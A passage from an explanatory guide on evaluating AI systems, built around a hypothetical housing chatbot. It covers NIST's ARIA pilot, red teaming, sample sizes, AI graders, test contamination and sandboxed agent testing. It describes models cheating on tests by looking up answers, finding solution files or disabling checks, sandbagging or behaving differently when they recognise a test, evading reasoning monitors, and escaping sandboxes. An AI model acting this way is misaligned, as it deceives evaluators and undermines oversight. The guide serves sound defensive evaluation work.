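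Calibration, in the design document, means that annotators meet regularly to discuss hard cases and try to reach consensus. If they cannot agree, NIST records the conflicting answers instead of taking a majority vote. Among the yes-or-no answers, the share of violations was 29% before calibration and 18% in the calibrated set. The calibrated set is much smaller and may contain a different mix of dialogues, so the lower share does not necessarily mean that the annotators were too strict at first. Trained annotators left 111 answers undecided, about one in seven, so whoever settles the doubtful cases has considerable influence over the final violation rate.

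### The scoring tree

NIST combined the annotations and questionnaires in its Contextual Robustness Index, a tree of scores from 0 to 10 in which a higher score means more risk. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how the scores are calculated. Evaluators first combine the answers to each question into one score. They then combine the question scores into one score from the annotators' answers and another from the testers', and average those two to get a score for each kind of test. The overall score is the highest of the three test scores. The earlier steps use means, except that some field-trial scores use medians.

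In the fixed-prompt test, for example, the meal planner scored 9.00 on basic functionality, 7.00 on the quality of its responses, 5.33 on guardrail violations, 4.24 on out-of-date information and 5.95 on a further question about usefulness. The mean of these, 6.30, is also the score for the whole fixed-prompt test, because there were no human testers to fill in a questionnaire. In red teaming, scores of 3.74 from annotators and 3.05 from the red teamers themselves give 3.39. In the field trial, scores of 3.56 from annotators and 2.03 from users give 2.80. The overall score is therefore 6.30, the highest of the three.

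| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field trial | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |
| TV spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Travel advice | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |

These figures can be compared along a row but not down a column. NIST warns that comparing the applications is not meaningful, because each is a different system doing a different task. Within each row, the scores differ by kind of test, and each kind produced the highest score for one application. The TV chatbot, for example, scored 2.29 with fixed prompts and 4.29 in the field trial, so an evaluator who ran only one of these tests would have missed the difference.

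Taking the highest score stops a good result on one test from hiding a bad result on another. An average would have given the meal planner 4.16 and made its poor results on the fixed prompts much less visible. But the highest score may come from the least reliable test, since a handful of prompts is more likely than a large sample to produce an extreme result by chance. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the meal planner's high fixed-prompt scores came from small samples and directly affected its overall score.

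The overall figure is therefore a poor summary on its own. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, called a single number "often insufficient" to describe a system's performance. A buyer of the meal planner would learn more from the 9.00 for basic functionality than from the overall 6.30, because the 9.00 points to something a developer could investigate.

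### Why the tests disagreed

Greenberg and colleagues suggest three reasons for the meal planner's results. Users may have missed problems that annotators caught, the chatbot may perform poorly on single automated prompts, or the prompts may not resemble the way people plan meals.

The first reason, that field testers overlooked problems, can explain only part of the gap. Annotators who read the same conversations should have found those problems, yet they scored the field dialogues at 3.56, far below the 6.30 they gave the fixed-prompt dialogues. The prompts themselves seem a more likely cause. They cover a single menu, and several are worded as replies in a conversation, beginning "Ok, thanks" or "Actually, this is what I meant". One asks for burgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". Because the script is fixed, it can't clarify a request after an odd answer, as a person could.

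The comparison is also uneven because annotators answered five questions about the fixed-prompt dialogues but more about the others, including whether the chatbot gave superfluous information. On the five questions common to all three tests, the meal planner averages 6.30 for fixed prompts, 3.41 for red teaming and 2.84 for the field trial, so the order stays the same. The TV chatbot averages 2.29, 3.74 and 2.88, so red teaming scores highest. The TV chatbot's high field score therefore depends heavily on the users' questionnaires.

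The results of those questionnaires depend on the formula used to combine the scores. The TV chatbot's users gave it middling scores of 5.00 each for unhelpfulness, incompleteness and dissatisfaction, but only 1.67 for inaccuracy and 0.0 for spoilers. NIST used the median of the five, 5.00. Using the mean, 3.33, would have cut the field score from 4.29 to 3.46, slightly below the red-teaming score, so the chatbot would have looked riskiest in red teaming instead of in the field test.

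The score of 0.0 for spoilers is odd too, because annotators gave the same field trial 3.26 for guardrail violations. Perhaps some users had not seen the series and so did not recognise spoilers. Or perhaps the chatbot mostly violated the guardrail by withholding harmless information, which would fit its middling scores for helpfulness and completeness. The published scores don't settle the question. An evaluator would need both the questionnaire and the annotations to notice the disagreement, because the chatbot would have received a perfect mark for spoilers on the questionnaire alone, and the annotations don't show that users saw no problem.

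### The limits of the pilot

The pilot is good evidence that different kinds of test can disagree about one system, since a few clear cases are enough, but it cannot show how often they disagree or which of them best predicts problems after release. Greenberg and colleagues drew on 196 annotated sessions and the opinions of 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, and they reported scores without margins of error. Schwartz and colleagues had planned to recruit the field testers from volunteers in the federal government, who may not use a chatbot as other people do. For a full-scale programme, they expected hundreds of red teamers and thousands of field testers.

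The stakes were also low. A red teamer trying to find out how a TV series ends has little reason to persist for weeks, but someone after a company's trade secrets might. NIST had yet to establish that how well a chatbot guards the ending of *Friends* predicts how well it would guard a patient's medical file. Schwartz and colleagues intended to check in every round of ARIA whether the stand-in tasks approximate the real risks.

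After the testing was over, NIST also chose which questions counted towards its measure of validity. That is reasonable in exploratory research, and NIST says ARIA is not for certification, but a release decision needs metrics fixed in advance. NIST expects to choose the questions at the design stage in future rounds.

The trial also lacked a comparison group. Every field tester used a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether people plan better meals with one than with a cookbook. Researchers call the improvement that AI makes to what people can do "uplift", and they can measure it by giving the same task to people with and without the system. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a notice dated 24 November, asked for comments on draft practices for such evaluations. The housing council could run a small test of this kind by asking one group of tenants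 to work out their entitlement with the chatbot and another to use the existing web pages.

The pilot has at least led to guidance others can use. In September 2026 NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of this kind of evaluation.

### Red teaming within a wider programme

The ARIA results suggest that red teaming is not sufficient on its own, although it gets more attention than the other two kinds of test and organisations sometimes rely on it alone. A red team working alone would have scored the meal planner at 3.39 and missed its much worse performance on plain requests for hamburgers. Schwartz and colleagues add that adversarial testing cannot reveal a system's benefits, so it informs a decision-maker only about the risks of release.

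Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that AI companies have reduced red teaming to hunting for flaws in finished models. The practice began in early nineteenth-century Prussian war games, in which red pieces represented the enemy, and armies and intelligence agencies later used it to challenge their own assumptions. An attack on the model alone will miss the many failures that come from earlier decisions or from the way the model interacts with its users and other software.

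They propose keeping model-level red teaming but adding a second level that covers a system from the first idea to its retirement. A red team would start by asking whether the problem needs AI at all and then, at the design stage, how people might misuse the system or rely on it too much. For the housing chatbot, someone might have pointed out early on that an online calculator with six questions would give the same answers with fewer errors, a suggestion that attacks on the finished chatbot would not produce.

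If red teaming includes questioning the business case, the data and the management, as Majumdar and colleagues propose, then "we red-teamed the system" could mean almost anything. A buyer can put a narrow requirement into a contract, such as 100 hours of attacks by people independent of the supplier and a full list of what worked, but a critical attitude is much harder to specify. It would be clearer to keep the term for adversarial testing and give the other reviews their own names and owners. This would preserve most of what Majumdar and colleagues want, since they too call red teaming only a small part of a more complete set of tools.

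Their point about follow-up is easier to accept. They argue that an organisation must record the problems a red team finds, rank them by risk, fix them and check that the fixes have not caused new ones. Otherwise, they say, the exercise is only for show. Findings may also never reach the people who could act on them. In October 2024 about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at an ARIA event in Virginia. They found 139 new ways to make the systems fail, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. NIST reportedly never published the results, so companies that did not take part could not use them to check their own products.

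The US Defense Department planned to turn the findings of a red-teaming pilot on chatbots for military medical services into repeatable datasets for testing other models, as Fox reported in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*. This makes up for a weakness of each method, because red teamers find failures that the writer of a fixed list of prompts would not have thought of, and testers can then use a fixed list to check whether those failures return.

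The housing council could do the same on a small scale. Suppose a red teamer discovers that the chatbot drops the savings limit when a user claims to work for the council. The supplier fixes the fault, and the council adds 20 variations of the trick to the questions it sends after every update. The council should then watch some ordinary tenants use the new version, in case the fix went too far and the chatbot now refuses to discuss savings with anyone.

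## How much a test result can show

Suppose the housing council's chatbot misstates a rule in 2 of 500 marked answers. The error rate is 0.4%, well under the council's limit of 1%. The council shouldn't call this a pass, although a supplier probably would. A chatbot that misstates the rules in exactly 1% of its answers would do this well or better in about one test in eight, so the result could easily be luck.

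Luck is a problem of reliability, which is how consistently a test gives the same result when repeated. Validity is how well the test measures what it is meant to measure in its intended use. A test can be reliable and still invalid. For example, if both advisers mark answers against last year's rules, they will agree with each other and make the same mistakes every time. NIST plans to define both terms in its TEVV standard. Engineers also call a system reliable when it keeps working without failure, which is a different property from the reliability of a test.

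Evaluators often divide validity further. Construct validity is whether the score measures the intended concept, and external validity is whether test results hold in real conditions. Both terms appear in *Best Practice* (2026), a guide to automated testing from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. According to the guide, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires external validity, internal validity (roughly, that the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test) and reproducibility.

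### The arithmetic of a 1% limit

The simplest case is a test with no errors. If the chatbot's true error rate is p, it answers one question correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent questions correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The council wants a chatbot with a 1% error rate to get through at most 5% of the time, so it needs:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07

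The smallest adequate test therefore has 299 questions, all answered correctly. For small limits, dividing 3 by the limit gives nearly the same number, here 300.

The council can then be "95% confident" that the true rate is below 1%, meaning that a chatbot with a true rate of 1% or more would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The chance that this particular chatbot is acceptable may not be 95%, because it also depends on how good such chatbots usually are.

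When the test finds errors, the council has to add up the probabilities of getting that many errors or fewer. If the true error rate is p, the probability of exactly i errors in n answers is C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i answers are wrong. With two errors in 500 answers and a true rate of 1%, the probabilities of zero, one and two errors are 0.7%, 3.3% and 8.4%. They add up to 12.3%, well above the 5% the council will accept.

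The upper bound is the value of p at which that sum falls to 5%. For two errors in 500, it is about 1.25%, so the council has not shown that the chatbot meets the requirement. For two errors in 700, the sum at a true rate of 1% is 2.9% and the upper bound is about 0.90%, so the chatbot passes.

| Errors allowed | Fewest questions needed | Chance that a chatbot with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
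| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% |

The last column shows that a small test can fail a good chatbot. One that makes half as many errors as the council permits would fail the 299-question test almost four times in five. With 2,000 questions and up to 12 errors allowed, it would pass about 79% of the time, so a supplier confident in its product should prefer the longer test. Statisticians call this way of choosing the number of questions power analysis, and the International Network recommends it.

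The council also applies its limit to each group of users. If one enquirer in ten has limited English, a random sample of 700 will include about 70 of them. Even a perfect score on 70 questions gives an upper bound of 4.2%, so the council needs at least 299 questions from that group.

Its rule allowing one fixed addition of new questions weakens the test only slightly. Suppose the council passes the chatbot at once if it makes no more than one error in 500 questions. If it makes two, the council asks another 200 and passes it only if it answers them all correctly. A chatbot with a true error rate of 1% then passes 5.1% of the time, barely more than intended. Each further addition would raise that figure.

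### When 700 answers count as fewer

The formula assumes that each test question is drawn independently from the questions tenants will ask. Suppose the council runs short of real enquiries and writes seven wordings of each of 100 questions. A chatbot with the wrong rule about lodgers will probably fail all seven versions of the lodger question, so those seven answers provide much less information than answers to seven different questions would.

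A rough correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for identical ones. With seven answers per cluster and a ρ of 0.5, the divisor is 4, so the 700 answers count as 175. With no errors observed, the upper bound on the error rate is then 1.7%. If all seven versions always succeed or fail together, the 700 answers count as 100 and the bound rises to 3.0%.

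NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its statistical guidance NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The council needs to know generalized accuracy, because next year's tenants will not ask exactly the questions in its test. For a fixed number of answers, it therefore learns more by asking new questions than by repeating old ones.

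Repeats are still useful for finding out what kind of failure a system has. NIST analysed 22 models on three benchmarks with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. A set of the models averaged about 83% on two tasks, one made up of word problems about tables and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. The average did not show that the models answered any given table question more consistently across repeats than any given logic question, but that their performance varied more from one table question to the next.

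A buyer cannot infer from a higher average score that an AI agent is consistent. Consistency matters to whoever has to fix the system, because a person can take over the failed tasks if they are always the same ones, but not if they change from run to run. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes running each task five times on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could also make an agent fail. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and newer models may do better.

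An unrepresentative sample does more harm than a small one, because nothing in the calculation reveals it. Suppose 5% of real enquiries concern lodgers and the chatbot gets 20% of those wrong. If its error rate on everything else is 0.3%, its overall error rate is almost 1.3%. But a test of 50,000 questions that included none about lodgers would put the rate at 0.3%, with a very small margin of error.

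Cases that the council's advisers consider difficult may not be the ones the chatbot is most likely to get wrong. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty that question writers assigned and the difficulty for the 22 models. Either different questions are hard for people and for models, or the writers' labels were poor. A random sample of enquiries, with extra questions from rare groups, is a safer starting point than a list of questions that people consider hard.

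### When an AI marks the answers

Marking 700 answers twice takes the council's advisers days, so evaluators often use another language model instead. A simple program can mark multiple-choice answers, but it usually can't tell whether two differently worded explanations of the savings limit mean the same thing. A language model often can, but it may make the same mistakes as the model under test because it is the same kind of system.

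Suppose an AI grader never rejects a correct answer but detects only half of the wrong ones. If it flags two errors in 700 answers, the upper bound of 0.90% applies only to errors it would detect. For all errors, the bound is 1.8%, and the chatbot no longer passes. A grader can also reject correct answers. If it rejects 1% of them, even a perfect chatbot will appear to make about seven errors in 700 and fail.

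The International Network advises evaluators to compare an AI grader's marks with human judgements on a representative sample. This check is weak for rare errors, though the advice is sound in general. If the chatbot's error rate is 1% and the advisers re-mark 100 answers, they will find about one wrong answer, so a grader that approved everything would agree with them about 99% of the time. The council should also give the grader a set of wrong answers, perhaps 100 in which an adviser has changed one rule, and count how many it marks as wrong. Invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the advisers should add real errors as tests uncover them.

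Evaluators can also use several graders or marking guides and measure how often they agree. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human marks to correct an estimate from a much larger set of machine marks. The council can then keep most of the savings, as long as its advisers mark the smaller set carefully. Human marks are also fallible, as the undecided annotators in NIST's ARIA pilot showed.

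Errors in the answer key can distort some measures more than others. The Princeton University researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, that made agents seem overconfident when they had solved the task. After the researchers removed tasks with known errors, nearly all the agents scored better at predicting their own success.

Automatic marking may also influence the choice of construct. The International Network warns that evaluators may drift towards qualities a machine can score easily. The council's AI grader could check the savings limit in seconds, but it would be much worse at judging whether a frightened tenant would understand the answer.

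### What NIST's draft asks of benchmark evaluations

On 30 January 2026, NIST published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, its voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models. The draft is mainly for the technical staff who run these evaluations at developers, buyers or outside evaluators. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that NIST considers these benchmarks best suited to structured, stable tasks with answers that evaluators can verify, and less useful where quality is subjective or people take part in the task.

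The draft has three parts. The table combines Smith's account of them with details from the Princeton comment, and the last column applies each part to the chatbot.

| Part of the draft | What evaluators should do | Housing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Define objectives and select benchmarks | State the construct and how they will use the results; record whether a benchmark measures the construct directly or is only a proxy | Treat a public reading test as a proxy and past housing enquiries as the direct measure |
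| Implement and run the evaluation | Make models comparable, stay close to real use and control costs; document settings, track results and look for bugs | Test the version, instructions and settings that the website will use |
| Analyse and report | Quantify uncertainty, share details and data, and limit claims to what the test covered | Report 2 errors in 700 with the upper bound, for general eligibility questions only |

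Most of this is ordinary good measurement practice, and an evaluator following it would avoid many of the mistakes described above. The Princeton University researchers praised the structure but wanted NIST to make reliability a core objective, with repeated runs, reworded prompts and deliberate faults such as timeouts. Their argument is strong for tests of agents, which can do serious damage in one bad run. It is weaker for a small council that has to pay for each extra answer and mainly needs an average error rate.

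As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have finalized the draft. NIST AI 800-3 is the draft's statistical companion. In July the International Network published its own guide, which builds on the draft and gives outside evaluators more detail, especially on adjusting prompts and settings to bring out what a model can do.

The guide's most useful rule is to keep the questions used to adjust a test separate from those used for the final result. Evaluators explore with two to five questions, tune their prompts on 70–80% of the rest, and save the other 20–30%, unseen, for a final run. This split works as a rough guide for large benchmarks, but it can leave too few final questions to test a strict limit. An evaluator who needs 299 final questions would need between 1,000 and 1,500 in total. The guide says that the number of questions usually matters more than the percentages, so the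 council could tune on 100 and keep 700 for the final run.

### Leaked questions and held-back data

A model may do well on a test because it saw the questions in training, which evaluators call contamination. Developers train language models on a lot of text from the internet, where many benchmarks and their answers are available. Contamination can also happen with private questions, for instance if the chatbot's supplier trained it on the same council emails that the council later uses for its test.

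Even a partial leak can let a chatbot pass a test it would otherwise fail. If 30% of the questions have leaked and the chatbot answers all of those correctly, an error rate of 1.3% on the rest becomes 0.91% overall.

Leaks can also occur during the test. According to the International Network, models can score well without solving the task, such as by searching for benchmark answers online, finding a solution file in the test environment or disabling a check that fails. Smith reports that NIST therefore treats internet access as a particularly consequential choice. Turning it off stops models from looking up answers online, but makes the test less realistic for a system that will search the web in normal use. In that case, evaluators can leave access on and read the transcripts for signs of cheating.

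The main way to prevent test questions from leaking into training data is to keep them secret. NIST (2026) took this approach in its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which opened on 24 July 2026. Data owners submit an original dataset that others cannot access and a task to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST tests them all in a closed environment, using the same data and metrics. NIST plans to publish every model's scores with measures of uncertainty.

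According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the program began with results from only one model and three image-analysis tests, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tasks, datasets and fields, and eventually to accept sensitive but unclassified government data. Developers take part voluntarily, so those who expect a poor score can decline.

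Keeping test questions secret prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes, so they have to trust whoever wrote the answer key. A developer can also partly fit a model to a hidden test without seeing the questions, by submitting 50 versions and keeping the one with the best score. To reduce this, the organiser can limit the number of attempts or replace the questions from time to time. Even then, a good score on hidden genomics images would not be evidence about the housing council's chatbot. The council needs its own secret questions, and if it sends them to a model on the supplier's servers, it should have a contract that forbids the supplier from keeping them.

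### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a harder problem because more questions won't solve it. If the chatbot behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, its error rate in ordinary use could exceed the upper bound of 0.90% by any amount. A larger sample would only measure its behaviour under test conditions more precisely.

Small details can distinguish a test from real use. The council removed tenants' names from its past enquiries, and if it replaced them with a placeholder such as "[NAME]", the test enquiries contain text that no real tenant would type. A multiple-choice format or an implausible story could provide a similar cue. The International Network treats such cues as a threat to external validity because they are unlikely to be present in real use.

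The easiest sign of test awareness to measure is a written remark, in the model's reasoning or its answer, that the request looks like a test. Evaluators can read the transcripts, search them for particular phrases, or have another language model scan them and check a sample of its findings against human labels. The resulting count is only a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The International Network describes measuring this unspoken awareness as an open line of research. A model able to evade monitors that read its reasoning would also pass the scan.

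A remark also does not prove that the model changed its behaviour. To find out, the council could send matched enquiries in two versions, one with placeholders and one with invented names, and compare the errors. This takes few enquiries for behaviour that occurs often but many for rare errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 0.3% and 1%, the council would need about 2,000 enquiries in each version. The comparison would test only the effect of placeholders, and the chatbot might respond to another cue that the council had not noticed.

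The International Network advises evaluators to report such remarks alongside the result and discuss how they affect its validity. If the council instead removed the suspect transcripts after finding two errors in 700, it could discard at most 72 before it had too few left for a pass. The remaining transcripts would not be a fair sample, because the oddly worded enquiries that prompt a remark may also be the hardest to answer. The model may also have recognised the test in some of those transcripts without saying so.

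Making tests more realistic is a better response. The council can use invented names, keep spelling mistakes, and send questions at the pace and in the format of the live website. It can also run a small trial with real tenants and mark a random sample of the conversations afterwards. These conversations contain no test cues, and nothing in them shows which ones an adviser will read. Any wrong answers would reach real tenants, so an adviser should check each reply before it goes out, at least at first.

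### Failing to find a capability

The chatbot's test measures how often a system goes wrong. Other tests check whether a model can do something at all, such as find a serious flaw in software. One genuine success proves that the model can do it, but failures, no matter how many, show only that it did not do it under those conditions.

Evaluators still have to check that a success is genuine. A model that guesses on a four-option question will be right about a quarter of the time, and one that finds the answer in a file left there by mistake has shown a different skill from the one being tested. A genuine success may also be hard to repeat. The Princeton University researchers note that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person who checks its work, but not to work alone.

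Many ordinary things can make a model fail at a task it can do. The prompt may be unclear, or the evaluator may have set the model's reasoning effort too low. Safeguards may make it refuse, which doesn't show that it lacks the ability. The company hosting the model may run a compressed or badly configured copy. The International Network recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores to catch a faulty copy, and recording whether safeguards were on. It also recommends capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until the test measures the model's abilities at the level relevant to the evaluation.

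A model might also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. It might then hold back in a test for a dangerous skill or behave unusually well in a test of honesty, and either result would look reassuring.

Suppose a model finds a particular kind of flaw in 0.5% of independent attempts. By the earlier formula, an evaluator who makes 299 attempts has a 22% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 99% chance of at least one. An upper bound of 1% per attempt may be reassuring for a chatbot that answers each tenant once, but it offers little reassurance when someone can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. The evaluator should therefore base the number of attempts on how many a determined user could make, which may be more than the evaluator can.

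A negative finding is more convincing when the evaluator shows that the method can detect the skill in a model that has it. The evaluator could give the same prompts and tools to a model that other evaluators have already seen find such flaws. If that model also fails, the test is probably at fault. If it succeeds, the evaluator has more reason to think the first model lacks the skill, although a different prompt might still get the first model to succeed.

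A test report should give the conditions along with the result, for example "no success in 299 attempts, with safeguards off and the highest reasoning setting". This is especially important when a company's safety framework sets a threshold for a dangerous capability, because a manager who reads "the model cannot do this" may approve a release that the narrower statement would not support. The finding also needs a date, since someone may find a better prompt or give the same model better tools a month later.

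## Isolated test environments for AI agents

Suppose the housing council's chatbot passes its tests, and the council now wants an agent that can act on what tenants write. When a tenant reports that her rent has gone up from £600 to £650 a month, the agent opens her claim, enters the new rent and sends her a letter. The chatbot's wrong answers did no harm in testing because only advisers saw them, but an agent's wrong action in the live system takes effect before anyone can check it. If the agent opened the wrong claim, it could change another tenant's benefit, and that tenant might fall behind with her rent before an adviser noticed.

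The tester also can't list the agent's actions in advance, because the agent chooses how to do the task and may try something nobody thought of. It therefore needs an environment where its actions have no outside effect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes free software for building such environments as part of Inspect, its framework for running evaluations. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* described accidental damage to infrastructure as AISI's main concern, although the institute was already running tests in which an agent is asked to try to escape.

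### The parts of the environment

The agent's commands run on a computer, and the tester must decide how far to separate that computer from everything else. A container gives a program its own files and settings but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with other programs on the same machine. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, says in *Isolation Levels*, a guide to its test software, that code which takes over a kernel controls everything running on it. AISI offers containers as an easy way to start and virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. A container is probably enough for an agent that updates rents, but not for a model being tested on its skill at breaking into computers.

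Network limits control what the agent can contact. In METR's software, a sandbox has no internet access by default, but a tester can request either full access or access to an allowlist of named addresses. These limits apply only to what runs inside the sandbox. Some model companies offer a web search that runs on their own servers, so METR advises testers to treat turning it on as granting network access.

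Limiting the agent's accounts and credentials matters as much as limiting its network access. If the agent holds a real password for the claims system, any gap in the network limits exposes real claims. The council should give it an account that exists only in the test and opens only invented claims. The key used to access and pay for the model also needs protection. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a trusted program outside the sandbox that makes all the calls to the model, so the agent's environment never contains the key.

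The agent still needs something to act on, so the tester builds stand-ins for the real data and services. NIST used simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tools in an early 2025 test of agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. A hijacked agent could send money from the simulated bank without moving any real money. The council needs a copy of its claims system filled with invented tenants, and a mail service that stores letters instead of sending them.

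The remaining parts deal with what the agent does inside those limits. Logs record its actions, a monitor compares them with the permitted scope during the test, and a person or program has the authority to stop the run. METR explains why even a well-sealed sandbox needs these controls: "Isolation bounds where the agent can go, not what it does." When the risk is high, METR recommends that a person review the agent's actions live and stop it if it exceeds the agreed scope.

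### One test run

The council prepares 300 invented cases. Before the first run, the head of the benefits service approves the task, the stand-in services and a written scope. The scope allows the agent to read and change the claim named in the message and to send the tenant one letter.

Inspect then creates a fresh sandbox for each case, so a mistake in one cannot affect the next. It copies in the case's files and runs a set-up script, which here starts the stand-in claims and mail systems. Next, the council's tester checks that the sandbox is isolated by trying to reach an outside website and the real claims system from inside it; both attempts must fail.

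Inspect runs outside the sandbox. It gives the model the tenant's message, then sends each command the model outputs into the sandbox and returns the result, until the agent finishes or reaches a limit. A scoring program then checks that the rent is £650, that the mail system holds one letter and that nothing else has changed. Without the last check, an agent could pass even if it had deleted a note about the tenant's disability.

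| Stage | What happens | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A manager agrees the task, services and scope | A dated decision with her name |
| Set-up | Inspect builds the sandbox and copies in the files | The configuration and software versions |
| Seal check | The tester tries forbidden connections | A list of attempts, all of which failed |
| Run | The agent acts and the monitor watches | The transcript, command logs and any alerts |
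| Scoring | A program compares the final claim with the expected one | The score and a copy of the final claim |
| Teardown | Inspect deletes the sandbox | A record that the clean-up finished |

Inspect normally deletes the sandbox at the end, so the tester has to copy out the final claim and the stored letters first. These copies are valuable because they don't depend on the agent's account. If the agent reports that it sent one letter but the mail system holds two, the copies show that the report is wrong.

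Logs can also have gaps. According to AISI's *Sandboxing* documentation, Inspect returns at most 10 megabytes of a command's output by default. If the output is longer, its built-in sandboxes keep only the end and don't report an error. A tester who needs the full output should have the command write it to a file. Inspect's trace logs record when each command starts and ends, which helps an investigator find one that never finished.

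In *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox*, Waseem, Hasan and colleagues (2026) treat approval decisions and audit logs as evaluation evidence, along with scores. They built a shared platform in Finland where companies and universities can try out AI systems. A control layer checks each user's identity, role, organisation and permissions before any AI service runs, and logs the actions that matter for governance. To test the platform, the team attempted forbidden actions, such as reaching another organisation's resources, and checked that the logs had recorded the attempts.

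Keeping the approval and the logs with the score lets the council see the conditions under which the agent was tested. If someone gave the agent access to a second database halfway through the 300 cases, a reader could tell from these records, but not from the score alone, that the later runs went beyond what the manager had agreed to.

The platform is a prototype, and Waseem and colleagues acknowledge its limits. It only simulates the allocation of computing power, so an approval doesn't yet give access to a real machine. The main components lack comprehensive automated tests, and the development and deployed versions kept their logs differently. The platform is meant to keep organisations apart and record their decisions, and the published tests don't show that it could contain an agent trying to escape. It also isn't a regulatory sandbox, because no regulator supervises it.

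### Isolation against realism

A sealed environment may differ from the agent's intended setting in ways that change the test result. The council's stand-in claims system responds immediately, while the real one often stalls on Monday mornings. An agent that receives no reply might enter the change again or send a second letter, and the sealed test would not reveal this.

Isolation can also reveal to an agent that it is being tested. In one AISI experiment, an agent worked out that it was in a sandboxed evaluation, partly from what it knew of the institute's work, so evaluation awareness can distort the results of sandboxed tests too.

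Connecting real services makes the test more realistic but weakens the isolation. If the council lets the agent use a commercial address-lookup service, the agent can send that company anything that fits in a query, including a tenant's name and debts. METR's strictest settings limit most allowed sites to requests that fetch information, but METR warns that even the address of a web page can carry data out. Many of AISI's evaluations still need outside services that AISI does not control, because it is hard to study, for example, how an agent handles hostile web pages without giving it access to the web.

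Testers can avoid part of this trade-off by building better imitations. The council can program its imitation claims system to stall at random, which tests the Monday problem without involving real claims. It can also run the same 50 cases with an imitation address service and then with the real one, using invented tenants both times. If the results match, the remaining tests can stay isolated. Good imitations take work to build, and nobody can convincingly imitate the whole internet, so the trade-off remains for agents that need broad internet access.

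Stronger isolation also makes some tests slower or impossible. In one of METR's most restrictive settings, a loop that launched programs one after another on half a processor started about 35 a second, compared with 410 in a more open setting. With 64 such loops running at once, the difference disappeared. Some browsers and older programs don't run in the hardened environments. The specialised chips that many AI tasks need don't work there either, so a tester who needs one must give up the separate kernel for that part of the test. METR suggests compensating by blocking internet access, monitoring more closely and requiring human approvals.

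### Four failures that need different remedies

In July and August 2026, several developers disclosed that models under test had reached outside systems. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* warns against treating these incidents as the same failure repeated. A remedy for one kind of failure may do nothing for another, as the council's agent shows.

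| Failure | Example at the council | Remedy | What would not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed barrier | A flaw in the container software lets the agent out | Repair the flaw and put a second barrier behind it | Rechecking the settings, which were correct |
| Wrong setting | Internet access is on, although everyone believes it is off | Test the connection before every run and make one person responsible for it | A stronger container |
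| Over-broad permission | The allowlist opens a whole file-sharing site for the sake of one download | Cut the list to what the task needs and discard the affected scores | Checking that the settings match the approved list |
| Out-of-scope action in an open test | The agent has approved access to email and writes to a real landlord | Set written limits, watch the run live and reconsider whether the test needs email | Repairing the barrier, because the agent did not cross one |

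In OpenAI's main incident, a barrier failed. The models from Anthropic and Meta had internet access because of wrong settings. In Anthropic's case, the company and its evaluation partner, a security-testing firm called Irregular, had misunderstood each other about whether the environment was offline. A clause naming the person who checks the connection would have addressed this directly. Irregular also ran the environments in Meta's case and in a separate case involving OpenAI's models. A fault at one supplier can therefore affect several developers, so each developer needs its own check.

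The over-broad permission occurred in the testing firm Frontier Security's evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An allowlist meant for software maintenance also let the model reach a site that held the benchmark's answers. This compromised the measurement but did not harm an outside organisation.

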